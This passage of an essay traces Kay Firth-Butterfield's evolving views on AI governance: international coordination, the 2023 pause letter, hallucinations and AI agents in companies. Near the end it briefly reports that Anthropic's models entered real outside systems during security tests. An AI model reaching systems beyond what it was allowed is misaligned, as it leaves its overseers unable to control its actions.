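Firth-Butterfield has mostly hoped that governments will coordinate by copying what works and by relying on principles she thinks people share. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that clearer principles or better summits can solve the problem, because they think governments already understand many of the risks but have strong reasons not to act. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little from an international agreement that restrains them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology if they regulate too strictly.

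They argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster, such as a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries agreed on international norms for nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. These examples show that a crisis can break a deadlock, but not how often it does. The paper treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

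Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, points to civil aviation as a more hopeful precedent, for which governments created a common international framework in 1944. Every government had an immediate reason to agree on aviation procedures, because an airline cannot fly to another country without that country's permission. AI lacks this advantage, since a company can often offer an AI service abroad without asking anyone.

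In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues think that many overlapping bodies would be better than one central regulator. They say no single body could keep up with AI or understand all its uses, and so disagree with UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had both called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. With several groups, in their view, one can fail without stopping the others, and governments can compare the results. They cite the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on a loose collection of organisations to set its technical standards. They admit that the internet also spread harmful information and needed security added later.

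Judging by her methods, this model is the closest to Firth-Butterfield's work at the Forum. Two countries can share a workbook for buying AI without asking the United States or China, but a network is much less useful when one country's restraint depends on another's. Kerry and colleagues accept this for military AI, saying that broader consensus is impossible unless the United States and China agree first. The same is probably true of superintelligence, since a company in one country could go ahead after another country's government had said no.

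Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a disaster by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks and giving public AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis. Their cases suggest that responses work best when they can use existing institutions and expertise. Voluntary standards and incident reports could therefore be valuable even if most governments ignore them for now, because officials would have something tested to turn into law.

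Britain will soon test how much countries will agree to without a crisis. It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international agreement on safeguards, which it wants before it introduces its own AI legislation (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). In November, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that the government would give full details of its priorities after the G20's Miami summit.

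Krasodomski (2026), who also co-wrote the Chatham House paper on crises, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on global safeguards but needs the United States and China to take part. Other countries could start sharing incident reports without those two, but many of the most important reports would have to come from American and Chinese companies.

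## Did generative AI change her position?

Generative AI changed the risks Firth-Butterfield discusses and the people she addresses more than it changed the forms of governance she prefers. By 2026 she was warning companies about false outputs and about AI agents, which take actions themselves to complete tasks, and she wanted every employee trained. She had also become more supportive of law, but as an addition to soft law.

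### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

Her article *2022 was a big year for AI development* appeared during the Davos meeting in January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. She picked out four advances: ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E, the programming system AlphaCode, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a robotic arm. Gato impressed her because it moved AI away from systems that do only one task.

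Some of her worries were old ones. She thought cultures with few pictures online might become even less visible as generated images spread, and that small firms in poorer countries lacked the money, skills and data to use AI. But she wrote that the main question for 2023 was how, and how much, people should use these systems, rather than whether the systems could be accurate and efficient. Her example was San Francisco, where officials considered letting the police use lethal robots, then reversed themselves after an outcry. She wanted all citizens to have a say in such decisions.

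She was also more favorable to regulation in the article than in her 2018 case for standards. She said businesses had adopted AI more slowly than expected because they were waiting for governments to set rules, and she expected that to change as European, American and Chinese rules took effect.

She discussed the same Davos meeting with Miriam Vogel on a podcast they co-hosted. The full title of the episode, EqualAI's *Davos in Review*, includes the question "Should we hit 'pause' on generative AI?" The show notes do not give her answer, so the episode is evidence that she discussed a pause but not that she wanted one.

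On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI.

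The Forum's monthly roundup of AI news, *AI leaders call for pause in systems training* (2023), appeared under Firth-Butterfield's name. It summarises the letter, names several famous signatories and quotes a reply of sorts from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It neither endorses the pause nor mentions whether she had signed it.

She probably signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early signatures, lists "Kay Firth-Butterfield" at number 1,263, with no job title or employer. The entry is likely hers because the name is unusual and the letter cites the Asilomar principles, which she helped draw up. But the copy is unofficial and lists several people twice. The institute says it verifies signatures by email and staff review, though the letter's page also gives an address for people whose names were added in error.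 The blog's copy does not show whether her entry passed those checks.

If the signature is hers, she signed a much stronger proposal than a workbook or a code of conduct. In 2018 she wanted governance to move as fast as AI, whereas the letter proposed slowing AI down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, explained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that governments tend to move slowly, so a pause would let regulation catch up. Her signature would not show that she supported every demand, including the moratorium, because people sign open letters for many reasons.

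### The TIME speech

By February 2024, when she accepted a TIME100 Impact Award, she was speaking less about particular products and more about who should be in control. In her speech, available on Dailymotion, she said people had to decide now whether they wanted to fly the plane themselves, as they do in *Star Trek*, or hand it over to AI. She did not want them to wake up in 2050 wishing they had talked about it earlier. She also warned about deepfakes, elections and threats to journalism.

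Most of the speech was about data. Firth-Butterfield's daughter is a pilot in the US Air Force, where by her mother's figures about 6.5% of pilots are women and only 3% of those women fly fighters. Men's records therefore far outnumber those of women like her daughter, which could matter if doctors used AI to treat her after an injury. Firth-Butterfield added that most data on heart attacks comes from white American men over 55. She said generative AI would overlook billions of people who have little data recorded about them unless users wrote very precise prompts. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot about chest pain might get advice that suits an older man unless she gives her age and sex, and she may not know that she needs to.

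She was applying her 2019 argument about local data sets to a new technology. She also mentioned two familiar remedies, better data and responsible preparation by organisations before they use AI. She proposed no new law in the speech, but a speech at an award ceremony would not usually include one.

### False records and agents

Her warnings to companies became more specific in 2025. She told Dallaway that companies should keep trade secrets out of tools like ChatGPT and let staff use generative AI only after the legal department approved it. She also described hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and worried that AI would come across its own errors and repeat them.

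In January 2026 she explained to The Innovator how this could happen inside a company. One global business had used AI to write a report that contained many hallucinations and was now part of its stored data. Suppose the report includes an invented market figure. A year later, an employee asks the company's AI tool for that figure, and the tool finds it in the report. The employee checks the source, sees a real internal document and reuses the number. Checking the report before it is stored works much better than checking afterwards.

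She thought the courts faced a similar danger, because English judges follow earlier decisions. If a judge relies on a case that AI invented, later judges may rely on that judgment. She said lawyers who file hallucinated material in Britain could be fined, lose their licence or go to prison, and that the heads of their chambers or firms could be liable too. Even careful barristers were finding false material in their opponents' documents, and one of her colleagues had found a deepfaked medical report in an injury case.

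Her newest concern was AI agents. She said many companies were letting departments build their own, and that agents without proper constraints could "create havoc really quickly". She wanted companies to decide what each agent was for, how people would use it and how to constrain it. An insurer might let an agent read claims and recommend payments, but not send money. If the agent misread a policy, an employee could notice before the insurer had paid 500 claims. A written warning to use AI carefully would be much less effective, because the agent works faster than anyone can read.

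Her warning looks stronger now than when she gave it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. If a leading developer can misjudge what its agents can reach, a company's marketing department probably can too.

### Two claims that need correcting

Firth-Butterfield told Dallaway in 2025 that generative AI "just predicts the next word" and is "not actually intelligent". The first claim is a reasonable description of how a language model writes. The model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. But "just" understates how difficult the prediction can be. A model cannot reliably predict the next line of a correct proof without getting the mathematics right. Developers also train models by rewarding correct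 answers.

By late 2026 AI models had proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her second claim is wrong if intelligence means the ability to solve new and difficult problems, but the evidence is much less clear if it means having thoughts and feelings like a person's. She made this narrower claim in CEO Monthly's *Coexisting With AI*, saying that AI "cannot think, feel or act like a human" and so should not take over human leadership jobs.

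She was probably simplifying for business readers in 2025, since she also worried that year about companies building superintelligence. The simplification may encourage people to check what a chatbot writes, but it prepares them badly for agents, because a model that only produces words can still delete files if other software runs those words as commands.

She also told The Innovator that generative AI is "hallucinating up to 60% of the time". She named no source, but the most likely one is a February 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

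That is a bad result, especially as the researchers chose excerpts that Google could trace within its first three results. But the study measured one narrow task, and the researchers said their findings should not be extrapolated to all models. The figure was also an average, with Perplexity getting 37% wrong and Grok 3 getting 94% wrong. Her "up to" presents it as a maximum, so she may have had another study in mind, or a secondhand version of this one. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, made clear that the figure was about citing news, a condition that people can easily drop when they repeat the number.

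Other tests give different figures because they measure different things. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a BBC study in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of AI assistants' answers about BBC news, and that a later study for the European Broadcasting Union found them in 37% of answers. These problems include poor sourcing as well as invented facts. None of these figures is a general error rate for generative AI, and all of them describe models that are old by late-2026 standards.

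Her advice to check everything is sound even without the 60% figure. Suppose a model gets only 1% of legal citations wrong, and a barrister files a document with 40 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A low error rate may even make people less careful, because they can check dozens of citations without finding a mistake. Employees who are told that AI is wrong 60% of the time, and then find it usually right, may stop believing the rest of their training.

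### Law as well as soft law

Most of what she recommended to companies in 2026 was still soft law: guidelines for agents, checks on documents and training for all staff. In CEO Monthly she called this "wise use", her term for responsible use, because people do not like being lectured about ethics. She found companies more willing to adopt safeguards when she showed that these would save them the cost of later problems.

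This works better when a company's mistakes harm the company itself, such as false figures in its own records, than when they harm other people. An employer may lose very little if its software unfairly rejects good applicants who never find out why. Law is more useful in such cases, and Firth-Butterfield has supported it by welcoming the EU AI Act and suggesting that job application forms disclose the use of AI. She also wants a new Geneva Convention for autonomous weapons. In 2018 she reserved formal regulation mostly for vulnerable people. She now supports it in more cases, but has not given up on voluntary methods for the rest. Her complaint to The Innovator about the lack of regulation suggests that she still sees self-governance partly as a stopgap, as she did in 2021.

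The bigger change is in her audience. At the Forum she wrote for ministries, procurement officials and boards. Her book, *Coexisting with AI* (2025), is for anyone, whatever their technical knowledge. It follows Shakespeare's seven ages of man and covers children's toys, education, AI companions, war, justice, business and care for the elderly. *New book urges leaders to put AI accountability first* (Salmon, 2026) emphasises its advice to leaders on oversight and risk, but Firth-Butterfield also wants employees to read the book, because they are customers and citizens too.

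She says that when executives ask her why their staff are not using AI, she replies that employees don't trust the technology and don't trust their employers not to sack them. Training may help with the first problem, but it can't do much about the second unless the employer also makes promises about jobs. Understanding AI also doesn't give citizens any power over it. A book can only prepare them to ask for a role in drafting the rules, which a multistakeholder process at least offers to some of them.

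### Other reasons for the change

Generative AI is the best explanation for her new warnings about hallucinations and agents, which were not everyday business problems in 2018. It explains her support for law less well, because she said in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, that regulation need not impede innovation. The EU AI Act gave her a finished law to explain to clients, but she already held this view of regulation.

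Leaving the Forum in 2023 may have made her freer to criticise companies and governments. But in her January 2023 article, written while she still worked there, she already treated regulation as useful and asked for citizens to have a say. She also kept a tie to the Forum, since an undated profile from Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, lists her as chief executive of the Forum-affiliated Centre for Trustworthy Technology.

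Her consultancy better explains why she talks so much about training and self-governance, since companies can buy both from an adviser but cannot buy a treaty. She was also promoting a book in January 2026, and told The Innovator that employees would understand AI better if everybody gave them a copy. Her advice on agents may still be right, but the interviews from that month probably overstate how much of her thinking is about what companies should do for themselves. That month she also gave evidence to Parliament, where the questions were about law.
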